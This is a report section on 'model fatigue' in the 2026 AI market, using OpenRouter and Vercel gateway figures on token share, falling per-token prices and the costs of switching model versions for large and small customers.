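### Model fatigue and lower prices

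By September 2026, CNBC was reporting on "model fatigue", the idea that customers grow tired of following, testing and adopting new models. The Information published an article titled *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. Tunguz expects each new leading model to win less business than the one before, because cheaper models are already good enough for many tasks.

On OpenRouter, about 84% of the tokens sent to the most popular models between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's best. In mid-August, six models handled 80% of this traffic, and their average score was about 77% of the frontier's. These figures exclude use of the labs' own apps and APIs, where the most expensive models may be more popular.

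Customers who choose cheaper models seem more likely to have become careful about price than to have lost interest in new models generally. GPT-6 Astra quickly won business on OpenRouter after its launch in September, and many of the cheap models gaining traffic were also new. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, up from 36% in July.

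Customers of Vercel's gateway have saved money by switching to cheaper models. The average price per token on the gateway fell 13.6% in July and another 23.2% in August, or about 34% in two months. It had risen by almost 20% in May, so the August price was about 20% below April's. Labs' price cuts explain little of the July drop, since Vercel calculated that the average would have stayed almost flat if customers had used the same mix of models as in June.

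The savings also varied widely. Among Vercel's larger customers, a quarter cut their cost per token by more than 30% in July, while another quarter paid at least 20% more per token. Teams that had been paying more than average tended to move to cheaper models, and those that had been paying less tended to move to more expensive ones. The higher price may be worthwhile if the customer gets better work for it.

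Whether switching to a new version is worthwhile depends partly on how much a customer uses the model. Suppose the new version cuts the bill by 40%, but testing and adapting to it costs $5,000 in staff time. A company that spends $50,000 a month on the model saves $20,000 a month and recovers the cost in about a week. One that spends $3,000 a month needs more than four months, by which time the lab may have released two more versions. Large customers can therefore benefit from almost every release, while small ones may spend more on testing than they save.

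Small customers can avoid much of this work by skipping versions. A developer who started with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 could have kept it for almost 13 months and moved straight to Opus 4.8, making one switch instead of five. But more changes then arrive together, often near a deadline. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) listed dates affecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, o3, ChatGPT's voice feature and Gemini 4's prices, all within twelve days.
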